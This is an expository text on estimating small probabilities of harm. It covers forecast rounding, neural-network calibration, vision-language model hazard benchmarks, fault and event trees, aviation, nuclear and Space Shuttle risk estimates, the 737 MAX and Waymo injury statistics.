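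|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.121 | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.162 | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.100 | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 0.032 | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

The superforecasters were the top 2% of performers each year. Their percentage losses from rounding look large partly because their error scores were so low, which makes a small absolute loss a large relative one. Still, rounding clearly reduced the best forecasters' accuracy the most, and it affected the untrained forecasters very little until the bins became very wide.

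The position of the bins mattered as well as their number. The US Director of National Intelligence recommends seven phrases for expressing probability, with narrower ranges near 0% and 100%. Rounding to those ranges reduced the superforecasters' accuracy by 1.7% instead of 10.2%.

Friedman and colleagues increased the number of bins until they could no longer detect a loss of accuracy. On average, this took 6.1 bins per question. The average superforecaster could use 11.3 bins, each about nine percentage points wide. These figures are cautious because a small loss is hard to detect without many forecasts. Forecasters randomly assigned to an hour of training could use about 0.6 more bins than the others, while education and skill with numbers made no detectable difference.

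The lowest forecasts are the most relevant ones for a robot. Rounding every forecast below about 14% to the middle of that range, about 7%, made the superforecasters' median Brier score 32% worse. Across all forecasters, it improved the median Brier score by 0.5% and the logarithmic score by 7.5%. Many people who said 1% or 2% would have scored better if they had said 7%. In comments published by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, Friedman says that precision helped most with very rare events, but among these low forecasts the benefit was clear only for the superforecasters.

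"Very rare" in this study also means a few percent. The finest scale used was whole percentages, and about three-quarters of the forecasts were multiples of five. The results are good evidence against replacing a skilled forecaster's numbers with a small set of words, but they provide no evidence about a third significant figure or any probability between zero and 1%.

### A million to one

People sometimes state much smaller probabilities. In 1977, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published experiments on people who were almost certain they were right. Participants chose between two answers to a factual question, such as which of two causes of death is more common, and gave the odds that their answer was correct.

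Someone who gives odds of a thousand to one that an answer is right should be wrong about once in a thousand such answers. In the experiments, more than one in ten of these answers were wrong. At odds of a million to one, several percent were still wrong, tens of thousands of times the rate the odds implied. Participants trusted their odds enough to bet money on them.

Factual questions of this kind tend to produce particularly strong overconfidence, so the error may be smaller in other judgments. Expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and American weather forecasters, who all get regular feedback, show little or no overconfidence. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain on a hundred days a year soon learns whether it rains on about ten of them, but someone who gives one-in-a-million forecasts could work for a lifetime without learning whether those forecasts are right.

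### Why a network's output isn't yet a probability

A neural network that classifies scenes produces a raw score z for each possible answer. A standard final step called softmax turns the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

output for answer i = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ))

If a neural network's raw scores are 4 for "safe" and 0 for "unsafe", the softmax formula converts them to 98.2% and 1.8%. Doubling both scores changes the outputs to 99.97% and 0.03%, although "safe" still has the higher score. Nothing in the formula ensures that 1.8% of scenes with the original scores will turn out to be unsafe, even though the outputs look like probabilities.

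Training usually pushes a network's output probabilities towards the frequencies in the training examples. But once the network classifies nearly all of those examples correctly, further training can still reduce the error by making the probabilities more extreme, and they may then be far too confident on new scenes. Farooq and colleagues, whose test of three models on robot recordings was described earlier, note that modern neural networks can be poorly calibrated, so they measured calibration as well as accuracy.

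An engineer can recalibrate a network using scenes that it didn't train on and whose outcomes she knows. Suppose the network output about 10% for "unsafe" on 1,000 of these scenes, and 200 of them were unsafe. She would then replace 10% with 20%. With that many outcomes, the new figure is typically off by about 1.3 percentage points.

Another method, *temperature scaling*, divides every raw score by the same number T, which the engineer chooses to best fit the known outcomes. With T = 2, the raw scores of 4 and 0 become 2 and 0, and the output for "unsafe" rises from 1.8% to 11.9%. This method needs less data than correcting each range of outputs separately, because the engineer has to estimate only one number.

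### Where the outcomes run out

Both methods have trouble with very small probabilities. Suppose the network gives each of 5,000 scenes a one-in-a-million probability of being unsafe, and all turn out to be safe. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as six in 10,000, which is 600 times the network's figure. This result gives the engineer no grounds for changing the network's output, but it doesn't confirm the output either.

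Temperature scaling gives an answer anyway, because it applies the same T everywhere:

| Original output | With T = 1.5 | With T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 25% |
| One in a million | One in 10,000 | One in 1,000 |

A few thousand outcomes in the 10% range could show which temperature fits better there. The figures in the bottom row differ by a factor of ten, and they rest on the assumption that a correction learned from common events also works for rare ones. Extending a bell curve from ordinary passes to collisions relies on the same kind of assumption.

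The usual summary of a network's calibration can hide this problem. *Expected calibration error* sorts predictions into bins by their stated confidence and takes a weighted average of the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (nᵦ / N) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

where nᵦ is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. Applied to the robot's ten forecasts, with observed frequency in place of accuracy, this gives 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. The *maximum calibration error*, which is the largest gap in any bin, is 0.20.

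Farooq and colleagues found that Qwen had the most reliable confidence and calibration of the three models they tested, but all three missed nearly all the unsafe frames in the recordings. Good calibration across all frames therefore wouldn't make Qwen's warnings dependable. A program that always answered "safe" with 71.6% confidence, the share of safe frames, would have an expected calibration error of zero on these recordings but would never detect danger.

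A network can also be well calibrated about something other than harm. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) examines networks that turn images and instructions into robot movements, and defines calibration by whether the robot completes its task. Averaging the network's confidence over several wordings of the same instruction reduced the calibration error for every model and task tested. Confidence calibrated this way is useful for deciding when a robot should ask for help, but it doesn't measure the probability of harm, because a robot can deliver a parcel and still bruise someone on the way.

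### Judging danger from pictures

Vision-language models, which take both images and text, can rate the danger of almost any scene, but recent tests suggest that the ratings often bear little relation to the actual danger.

*Can Vision-Language Models Assess Proxemic Risk from Egocentric Robot Images?* (2026) tested three models on pictures from a robot's camera, where the danger depended on how close people were. Overall, the models scored close to random guessing. Two of them almost never recognised high danger, even after extra training. The third, a version of Qwen, sometimes recognised it, but it located people no more accurately in the scenes it rated correctly than in those where it missed the danger.

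Models also misjudge how severe a danger is. In *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026), which covers household accidents, smaller models tended to overestimate severity, while some medium-sized ones seriously underestimated it. Larger models estimated severity most accurately. But the models that were best at detecting unsafe actions raised so many false alarms that the researchers considered them impractical.

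Even if a danger score makes a robot safer, the score may not contain information about the scene. *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (2026) reports a driving-simulator experiment in which 28.1% of runs ended in catastrophe without a vision-language model. Using the model's confidence score reduced this to 19.2%. When the researchers replaced the score with a constant, the rate was 17.6%, so the improvement didn't depend on what the model saw.

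Asking a model to state its confidence in words or numbers has a similar weakness. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) describes a test in which a model wrote down what it saw and how it reasoned, then rated its confidence in each from 0 to 10. When the researchers changed parts of that record, the model's confidence in what it saw hardly changed in 64% to 73% of cases. After training meant to improve calibration, the figure was 70% to 79%. Such training could make a model's confidence match its accuracy on average while the rating still reveals little about the scene in front of the robot.

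### One room and two instructions

*GuardianBench* (Lu, Liu et al., 2026) tested whether models can connect a danger to the action that causes it. Each of its 1,512 scenes comes with a safe instruction and an unsafe one. In one living room, for example, lighting a scented candle on the coffee table is safe, but lighting it and putting it on the windowsill next to the curtains is not. A model has to approve the safe instruction and reject the unsafe one. Since the picture is the same for both, it can't succeed by judging how dangerous the room looks.

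Lu and colleagues tested 16 models but excluded three from their main averages because those three were related to models that helped create the test. On average, the other 13 approved 88.1% of the safe instructions but rejected only 30.1% of the unsafe ones. Each pair had one safe and one unsafe instruction, and the models judged both correctly in 24.1% of pairs and gave the same answer to both in 70%. On a smaller set of 50 real photographs, all 16 models judged both instructions correctly in an average of 49.4% of pairs. For about 78% of the missed hazards, the model's written explanation didn't mention the crucial object or detail, based on a check by another AI model.

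Lu and colleagues trained two small models to give the correct answer a higher output, and both then got 90.8% of pairs right, up from 27.7% and 10.2%. This training, which they call "verdict calibration", moves the boundary between "safe" and "unsafe" but doesn't check stated probabilities against frequencies.

Half of the test instructions are unsafe. One of the trained models flagged 92.7% of the unsafe instructions and wrongly flagged 2% of the safe ones, so about 98% of its warnings were correct. In a home where one instruction in 1,000 is unsafe, only about 4% of its warnings would be correct at the same error rates. Anyone reading the model's output as a probability of danger would have to adjust it for how common unsafe instructions are in that home.

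### What a five-step scale can express

The models in *GuardianBench* only answered "safe" or "unsafe". Human experts scored each unsafe instruction from 1 to 5 for the severity of the harm and from 1 to 5 for its likelihood, then multiplied the two scores. They kept an instruction only if the product was at least 9.

With a scale like this, an expert who can't defend a probability of 0.03 may be able to defend "unlikely", and different experts can reach the same answer. When a second group of annotators rescored a sample, agreement on the final labels was 0.83, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Coarse steps are also easier to check against outcomes, because each one covers many cases.

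The main loss is among the least likely hazards. A hazard with a likelihood of 1 can score at most 5, even if it would kill someone, so it can never reach 9. Lu and colleagues discard such cases instead of calling them safe. This keeps their labels clear, but it leaves the test with no hazards that are both very unlikely and very severe. A robot that used the same rule to decide what to do would ignore every such hazard.

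Multiplying likelihood and severity ratings can also give very different risks the same score. If a likelihood of 2 means one in 100 and a likelihood of 5 means almost certain, a one-in-100 chance of death (severity 5) and a near-certain bruise (severity 2) both score 10. But if a death counts as 10,000 times as much harm as a bruise, the expected harm from the first risk is about 100 times that from the second.

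The scale also can't show most improvements in a robot that is already fairly safe. If the lowest step covers everything below one in 1,000, reducing the risk of a pass from one in 2,000 to one in 200,000 leaves the score unchanged. Steps based on powers of ten would show that improvement without implying much precision. The forecasting results also support putting more of the steps near zero, where the Director of National Intelligence's narrower ranges preserved most of the superforecasters' accuracy.

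### Keeping the digits and reporting fewer

A robot still has good reason to keep the extra digits while calculating. In the 25-step journey described earlier, a risk of 0.42% per step gave a total of 10%. If the robot rounds the risk of each step to the nearest whole percent, it gets zero for every step and zero for the journey. Rounding to one significant figure, 0.4%, gives a total of 9.5%, which is close enough here but adds an error for no benefit.

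Extra digits can help to compare actions. A robot might calculate a risk of 0.00213 for one path and 0.00188 for another, with both figures far too low because its model underestimates how often pedestrians change direction. If the error lowers both risks by the same proportion, the second path is still safer, and rounding both figures to 0.002 would hide this. But if the errors in the two figures are unrelated, the difference between them may not show which path is safer.

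For a person reading the result, "about 2 in 1,000" is better than "0.00213". A reader could take the longer figure to mean that the robot can distinguish 0.00213 from 0.00214, which would take hundreds of thousands of injuries to confirm. "About 2 in 1,000" also can't be mistaken for 70%, as "a fair chance" can. If past checks show that the estimates are often wrong by a factor of three, the report should give a range, such as 0.7 to 6 in 1,000. When a risk is very small and there are no outcomes to check it against, it may be most useful to report how many passes the engineers have observed and under what conditions.

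Even if a report rounds its probabilities, the robot may still act on digits that the evidence doesn't support. With a limit of 0.2%, it would accept a path with a calculated risk of 0.199% and reject one at 0.201%, though nobody could justify treating them differently. An engineer who thinks the estimates may be too low by a factor of two can set the planner's limit at 0.1%, so that an accepted path stays within 0.2% even if its real risk is double the calculated one. She can get that factor from a calibration curve for common events, but for rare injuries she has to judge it herself, taking into account the chance that the whole analysis is flawed.

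## Predicted accident rates in aviation, nuclear power and spaceflight

Engineers were calculating the probability of rare disasters in aircraft, reactors and spacecraft long before anyone did so for delivery robots, so some of their predictions can now be compared with later accidents. Their calculations usually start from the failure of parts. An engineer lists the hazards, works out which combinations of failures could cause each one, multiplies and adds the failure probabilities, and compares the result with a target.

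### A fault tree for an emergency stop

A *fault tree* starts from an unwanted event and works back to its causes. For example, a factory robot arm might have an emergency stop button with two electrical contacts. Each contact controls its own relay, and either relay can cut the power to the motors. The unwanted event is that someone presses the button and the arm keeps moving.

Each contact and its relay form a channel. A channel fails if either part sticks, so the two causes meet at an OR gate, where the engineer adds their probabilities (a good approximation when both are small). The arm keeps moving only if both channels fail, so the channels meet at an AND gate, where she multiplies. With invented probabilities of 0.0002 for a stuck contact and 0.0008 for a stuck relay, this gives

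one channel: 0.0002 + 0.0008 = 0.001

both channels: 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

or one failure in a million presses. As with the three safety valves in the factory hall, multiplying assumes that the failures are independent. But a power surge could weld both relays shut, or a technician could bypass both channels during a repair and forget to reconnect them. Engineers call this *common-cause failure*. A simple way to include it, the beta-factor method, is to assume that a fixed fraction β of each channel's failures disables both channels at once. If β is 10%, the 0.001 splits into 0.0001 for shared causes and 0.0009 for independent ones:

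0.0001 + 0.0009 × 0.0009 ≈ 0.0001

The stop now fails once in 10,000 presses, 100 times as often as in the first calculation, and shared causes account for nearly all of these failures. A third identical channel would have improved the first result to one in a billion, but it would leave the second at one in 10,000 if the shared causes disable all three channels. Using different types of relay in separate cabinets would help more. β often comes from a checklist or an engineer's judgement, because a single factory will see too few shared failures to measure it.

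An *event tree* runs in the other direction, from a first event to its possible outcomes. Suppose workers reach into the path of the moving arm 20 times a year. A light curtain, a set of beams that should stop the arm when a hand interrupts them, fails one time in 1,000. In half of those failures, someone presses the emergency stop in time.

| After the light curtain fails | Times per year | Result |
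|---|---|---|
| Someone presses the stop in time and it works | 0.01 | No injury |
| Someone presses the stop in time and it fails | 0.000001 | Injury |
| Nobody presses the stop in time | 0.01 | Injury |

The arm injures someone about once a century. If the factory's target is one injury in 1,000 years, that rate is ten times too high. The tree also shows that money would be better spent on the light curtain than on the emergency stop. A light curtain that failed a tenth as often would meet the target, while a perfect emergency stop would prevent only one injury in a million years. This conclusion depends on how often a worker reacts in time, which is the least certain number in the tree.

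The two safety devices may also share parts. If the light curtain cuts the power through the same relays as the button, a relay failure can disable both. If a tenth of the light curtain's failures are relay failures, the figure in the middle row of the table rises from 0.000001 to 0.001.

### Where one in a billion comes from

Aviation's best-known target is that a catastrophic failure should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the American aviation regulator, traces the number to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that 10% of them came from the aircraft's systems. They then assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 failure conditions that could cause a catastrophe, and gave each an equal share:

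0.000001 × 0.1 / 100 = 0.000000001 per flight hour

Regulators divided the total allowed risk among a round number of 100 failure conditions because adding up every hazard on an aircraft to check the total was impractical. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, each exactly at its limit, would therefore have three times the intended total risk. The FAA says that its figures aren't goals for the accident rate. It has kept them because it considers aircraft designed under the whole system acceptably safe.

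Less severe failures have looser limits:

| Class | Typical effect | Approximate limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

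Each class has a limit 100 times stricter than the one before. If the limits are meant to allow the same expected harm in every class, they imply that each class is 100 times worse than the last.

To have an aircraft approved, a manufacturer needs more than a calculation that meets the limit. The design must generally ensure that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure appears. If experience shows that a catastrophic failure can happen, a calculated probability of one in a billion doesn't satisfy the rule. The manufacturer must also study whether failures assumed to be independent could have a common cause, such as a fire, a burst tyre, a maintenance error or a fault in nearby equipment.

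Separate limits apply to failures that can go unnoticed. In one of the FAA's worked examples, a catastrophe requires two failures. One has a probability of 0.00000025 during a 2.5-hour flight. The other is hidden, and because mechanics check for it only every 1,000 hours, the probability that it is already present can reach 0.004. The product is one in a billion, but the design is still unacceptable because the hidden failure's probability exceeds the limit of 1 in 1,000. Without this limit, a design could pass because one failure was very unlikely, even if the backup was rarely checked.

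The FAA also accepts that component failure rates are imprecise, so a calculated probability up to three times the limit for catastrophic failures can still count as "on the order of" one in a billion.

For some hazards, the FAA doesn't ask for this calculation. Aircraft evacuations vary too much for it to define realistic scenarios, so it requires particular design features or reliability tests for the escape equipment. Complex software has too many possible states to test exhaustively, and Butler and Finelli showed that nobody could run it long enough to confirm a failure rate of one in a billion. The FAA therefore accepts evidence that the developers followed a rigorous process. It also considers pilot error rates infeasible to calculate.

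### Grading risks on the factory floor

Many other industries use IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems. It defines four *safety integrity levels* (SILs). Each SIL rating applies to a single safety function, such as stopping a robot arm when a hand interrupts a light curtain.

| Level | Probability of failing when needed, for functions used once a year or less | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions used more often |
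|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 to 10 in a million |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.1 to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10 to 100 in a billion |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 to 10 in a billion |

The engineer estimates how often harm would happen without the safety function and how often the owner will accept it. If a tank would overflow once every two years without an automatic cut-off, and the owner will accept one overflow in 1,000 years, the cut-off may fail at most one time in 500, which is safety integrity level (SIL) 2. The standard also requires stricter design and checking methods at higher levels. For software, the level mostly describes those methods, since nobody has measured a failure rate.

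British safety law takes a different approach, known as ALARP, which requires employers to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an employer can refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The Health and Safety Executive, the regulator, treats a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 as the most a worker should face and 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those figures, employers must keep adding precautions until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

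Suppose a safety guard would lower one worker's yearly risk of death from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100,000 for ten years. It would prevent 0.0004 deaths on average, and if preventing a death is worth £2 million, the benefit is £800. An employer should probably buy the guard if it costs £1,500, because that isn't grossly out of proportion to the benefit, but not if it costs £50,000. If the true risks were ten times the estimates, the benefit would be £8,000, and even a £15,000 guard would be reasonable. Keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) therefore still depends on the estimate, but an employer can't stop reducing risk just because the estimate meets a target.

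For machinery, including many robots, engineers often use ISO 13849, which is coarser still. The designer makes three choices: whether the likely injury is slight or serious, whether people are exposed to the hazard seldom or often, and whether they could avoid it. The answers give a required performance level from a to e:

| Injury and exposure | Avoidable | Scarcely avoidable |
|---|---|---|
| Slight injury, seldom exposed | a | b |
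| Slight injury, often exposed | b | c |
| Serious injury, seldom exposed | c | d |
| Serious injury, often exposed | d | e |

Level d allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, and level e fewer than one per ten million.

These classes are coarse because a designer has no injury records for a machine that nobody has built yet. As with the five-step scales in *GuardianBench*, a class is easier to defend than an exact probability, but the result jumps at each boundary. Guidance in the 2015 edition suggests treating exposure more often than once every 15 minutes as frequent, so a worker who reaches in every 14 minutes can put the machine in a higher level than one who reaches in every 16. ISO 13849 also sets a threshold for common-cause failure, requiring a two-channel design to score at least 65 points out of 100 for precautions such as separating the wiring and using different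 technologies.

Bell (2019), in *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination*, assessed a large robot that drives itself through orchards. The robot needed level d or e, depending on how much contact it would have with untrained people. Both levels appear only in the rows for serious injury. Bell called these requirements very demanding and proposed several layers of different sensors to reduce common-cause failures.

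Bell's most reliable pedestrian detector worked by detecting the reflection from high-visibility vests. In tests within four metres, it found everyone wearing a vest and gave no false alarms. But untrained visitors, whose presence could raise the requirement to level e, may be the least likely to wear one. The failure rates in ISO 13849 cover sensors that break, but not how often a working sensor will fail to recognise someone.

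ISO 10218 is the main standard for industrial robots, and the 2025 editions of both its parts include earlier guidance on robots working beside people. ISO 3691-4 (2023) covers driverless industrial trucks, including many warehouse vehicles. ISO 13482 (2014) covers personal care robots, and by 2025 ISO had drafted a broader replacement for service robots. The latest edition of the main part of ISO 13849 dates from 2023, and the second edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010.

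### One core melt in 20,000 reactor-years

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 used fault trees and event trees to estimate the risk from American nuclear power stations. It put the probability of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, compared this with the record of the world's commercial reactors, which had run for about 15,000 reactor-years. Three accidents had involved core melting, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, which is one per 5,000 reactor-years, or four times the predicted rate.

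Three accidents are too few to measure the rate well. If the prediction were exactly right, three or more would happen in 15,000 reactor-years about 4% of the time. The count also depends on what counts as one event. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima because the same tsunami disabled their power supplies, so counting each reactor separately gives five meltdowns in 15,000 reactor-years, or one in 3,000. No further core melt occurred in the decade after the count by Benjamin and colleagues. With roughly 440 reactors in the world, including that decade lowers the rate to about one accident in 6,500 reactor-years.

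The comparison isn't quite fair either, because the study covered American reactors and Chernobyl had a very different Soviet design. Three Mile Island was the only American accident in the comparison, and one accident isn't enough to show whether the study's prediction was right.

The causes of the accidents are more informative than the count. Benjamin and colleagues attribute only Fukushima to a kind of risk that analysts already knew about. The Three Mile Island accident became a core melt mainly because the control room lacked adequate diagnostic equipment, a factor the study had left out of its estimate of emergency cooling failure. At Chernobyl, the operators took actions that such analyses didn't cover. The study's larger error came from omitting risks like these. It may have estimated the risks it included fairly well, since counting only Fukushima gives one accident in 15,000 reactor-years,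 which is close to the prediction, but one accident is very weak evidence.

### Two Shuttles in 135 flights

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger*. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that working engineers at NASA put the risk of losing a Shuttle on a given flight at about 1 in 100, while managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

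NASA lost two space shuttles in 135 flights, *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, as NASA managers estimated, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million. If the risk had been 1 in 100 per flight, it would have been about 39%.

NASA officials had argued that the probability of success on a crewed flight was "necessarily very close to 1.0", and they preferred engineering judgement to numerical probabilities. The managers' figure did not come from a fault-tree analysis. Feynman used flight records, which showed that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets had failed, about 1 in 25. He thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs and that careful selection of parts might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100.

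Richard Feynman counted about 16 serious failures of the Space Shuttle's main engines in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so the chance of a surprise was about 1 in 500 per engine per mission, excluding problems that engineers already knew about. Engineers at the manufacturer estimated the total chance of failure, including known problems, at 1 in 10,000, NASA's engineers at 1 in 300, and NASA's managers at 1 in 100,000.

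Feynman also described how officials misread a warning. Before a booster rocket joint failed on *Challenger*, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in such joints on earlier flights. An experiment showed that a seal failed only when cut three times as deeply as the worst erosion in one earlier flight, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. But engineers hadn't designed the seals to erode at all. The erosion was evidence that nobody fully understood the joint, and the next flight might have eroded a seal much more deeply.

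Formal *probabilistic risk assessments*, which combine fault trees and event trees for a whole system, were more accurate than the managers' estimates but also varied widely. Benjamin and colleagues collected earlier estimates, including 1 in 35, 1 in 131, 1 in 234, and a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) used NASA's final model, which included the lessons of both accidents, to recalculate the risk at key points in the programme. The recalculated risk for the first flight was about 1 in 12, according to Benjamin and colleagues. A news report on collectSPACE, a space history website, gives 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next 16.

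Hindsight may have made those figures too high. If the risks in the news report were right, NASA had only about a 7% chance of completing the 24 flights before *Challenger* without a loss. It may have been lucky. The record rules out the managers' figure, but it doesn't confirm 1 in 10.

The recalculated risk fell and then rose as NASA gained experience. Hamlin found little improvement over the first 25 flights, because NASA hadn't dealt with the main causes of danger. The redesign after *Challenger* cut the total risk by about 40%. NASA later stopped using Freon to apply foam to the external fuel tank, to comply with a directive. More debris then hit the Shuttle during launch, and the estimated risk rose by about 80%. Foam from the tank later damaged *Columbia*'s wing. An assessment made before NASA stopped using Freon would have underestimated the risk of the flights that followed.

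### Three crews and a faulty sensor

Boeing had identified the hazard in the 737 MAX but misjudged how pilots would respond to it. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the American accident-investigation agency, the NTSB, examines a control function called MCAS. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS adjusted the tail to push the nose down. Pilots could counter this with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS acted again after five seconds.

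A wrong reading from one sensor was enough to activate MCAS. Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated when it shouldn't, the pilots would quickly recognise the problem, counter the movement and, if it continued, follow a known procedure to switch off the automatic adjustment. On that basis, it classified the failure in normal flight as "major". On the FAA's current scale, a major failure is allowed to happen 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one, and the ban on single failures applies only to the catastrophic class.

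Boeing tested its assumption with pilots in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would, but it didn't simulate the faulty sensor that could cause the movement. In a real aircraft, that fault also shook the captain's control column and produced warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, so the problem was harder to diagnose than in the simulator.

In October 2018, a Lion Air crew in Indonesia eventually switched off the automatic adjustment, switched it back on, saw the problem return, and switched it off again. They landed safely. On the aircraft's next flight, a different crew countered MCAS more than 20 times in six minutes before losing control. All 189 people on board died. The FAA then issued an emergency instruction telling pilots which procedure to use. Four months later, an Ethiopian Airlines crew appears to have switched off the adjustment with the aircraft still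 out of balance, then switched it on again shortly before the crash. All 157 people on board died. The NTSB found that the three crews responded differently and that none of their responses matched Boeing's assumptions.

To see how much the classification depended on the pilots, suppose a sensor fault wrongly activates MCAS once in 100,000 flight hours, the current limit for a major failure. To keep the resulting crashes below one in a billion flight hours, crews could fail to cope with at most one in 10,000 activations. Two of these three crews crashed. They aren't a fair sample, since investigators looked at these flights because of the crashes. But at one failure in 10,000, two crashes would be expected only after about 20,000 activations.

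The mistake was in the severity classification, so better data on the sensor wouldn't have corrected it. A designer could make the same mistake with a delivery robot by classifying a blocked pavement as minor on the assumption that people will step aside. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider all the warnings that a fault could produce, and that the FAA develop better ways to check assumptions about pilots. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already found in 2002 that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error in operating a particular design.

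### Can the ranking be right when the total is wrong?

Defenders of probabilistic risk assessment often argue that it is mainly useful for finding a system's weak points. In the robot arm's event tree, the light curtain would still deserve attention before the emergency stop even if the total were wrong by a factor of five.

Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, but the Reactor Safety Study found that small leaks and ordinary disturbances contributed more to the risk. The accident at Three Mile Island four years later began with an ordinary disturbance, which became a small leak when a valve stuck open. The study had identified the right kind of accident, although it left out the control room's poor instruments.

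NASA also found the method useful. *Use of PRA in Shuttle Decision Making Process* describes how managers used the Shuttle model in reviews before launch and in deciding whether to fly a mission to the Hubble telescope. *Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment (SPRA) Iteration 3.2* proposes using the model to spot new sources of danger. Hamlin calls such a model an effective tool for measuring the main sources of risk. But these are NASA's accounts of its own method. Showing that the ranking worked would require evidence that higher-ranked risks caused more trouble than lower-ranked ones, or that decisions based on the ranking prevented accidents.

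Hamlin's results also count against the defence, because the Shuttle's main sources of danger became apparent only after *Challenger* and *Columbia*. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that, just before *Challenger*, the real risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have given at the time, mainly because of dangers that the two accidents later revealed. Even a perfect ranking of the recognised risks would have covered only about a fifth of the total, so reducing the highest-ranked ones could have left most of the danger in place.

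Predicted accident rates often leave out human error. In *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, Williams, Ross and Nieberding say the Shuttle assessments were too optimistic largely because they omitted human causes. They reviewed more than 50 failures and other serious incidents, mostly in spaceflight, and found that human error was a far more common underlying cause than failed hardware. In 1999, for instance, someone entered a zero instead of a one in a rocket's flight software, and the rocket left a military satellite in a useless orbit. The software checks missed the mistake, and launch staff noticed something odd but didn't follow it up. A fault tree made up only of component failures would not include these errors.

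Williams and colleagues therefore proposed estimating risk from expert scores for human causes, such as insufficient testing. They tried this on the Titan IV rocket with a Centaur upper stage and calculated a failure probability of 4.46%, compared with an actual rate of 6.67%. But the scores for individual causes differed considerably from what had happened, which they attribute to major changes in the organisations involved. This is the opposite of what the defence claims for risk assessment, which is that the breakdown can be right even when the total is wrong. Although this was only one test, it shows that a roughly correct total doesn't mean the causes are ranked correctly.

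Shared causes of failure can also change a ranking. In the first fault tree for the emergency stop, adding a third channel appeared to give a thousandfold improvement, but it made almost no difference once the tree included shared causes. An engineer should therefore repeat the ranking with different assumptions about independence and human behaviour, and trust only the priorities that stay the same.

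She can also use the historical record to allow for risks the analysis left out. Benjamin and colleagues suggest leaving a margin between the calculated risk and the limit. They estimate that the total risk before the equivalent of a first launch was about 10 times the known risk for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets and 3 times for the American Atlas. The two were about equal for the Delta rocket, because its engineers had started from an earlier rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. For reactors, the real risk was 4 to 10 times the figure in the Reactor Safety Study. If a robot manufacturer has a limit of one serious injury in a million hours and chooses a factor of 10, its calculated risk must be below one in ten million hours.

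This is a more practical version of the correction by Ord and colleagues, because it uses a record of past surprises instead of a guess about flawed arguments. Choosing the factor still takes judgement, since a new kind of robot may resemble Soyuz more than Delta. The margin matters most when a system is new. Cross and Vesely report in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that new rockets failed significantly more often in their early flights than risk assessments had predicted, because the assessments usually described a mature vehicle. Benjamin and colleagues found that the total risk typically halved after about 40 flights, as engineers investigated each failure and fixed its cause. Most of those rockets had no crew, but a delivery robot's early failures could injure people on the pavement.

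## Driverless cars: crash statistics and accident investigations

Driverless taxis have worked among the public long enough to build a record of injuries per mile, which few other robots have. Investigators of some of their worst crashes also reconstructed what the software predicted in the final seconds. Most of the mileage record comes from Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project and opened a driverless taxi service in Phoenix in 2020.

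### Three serious crashes instead of 58

Waymo's latest figures, published in September 2026, cover 271.3 million miles driven through the end of June 2026 with no human driver in the car. The cars drove in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company reports 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone than its benchmark for human drivers, a difference of 55 crashes.

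The unrounded reduction is 94.82%, or 55 fewer serious crashes than the benchmark. The benchmark is therefore about 58 serious crashes (55 / 0.9482), and Waymo's cars were in about three. The city figures are consistent with one crash in Phoenix and two in San Francisco.

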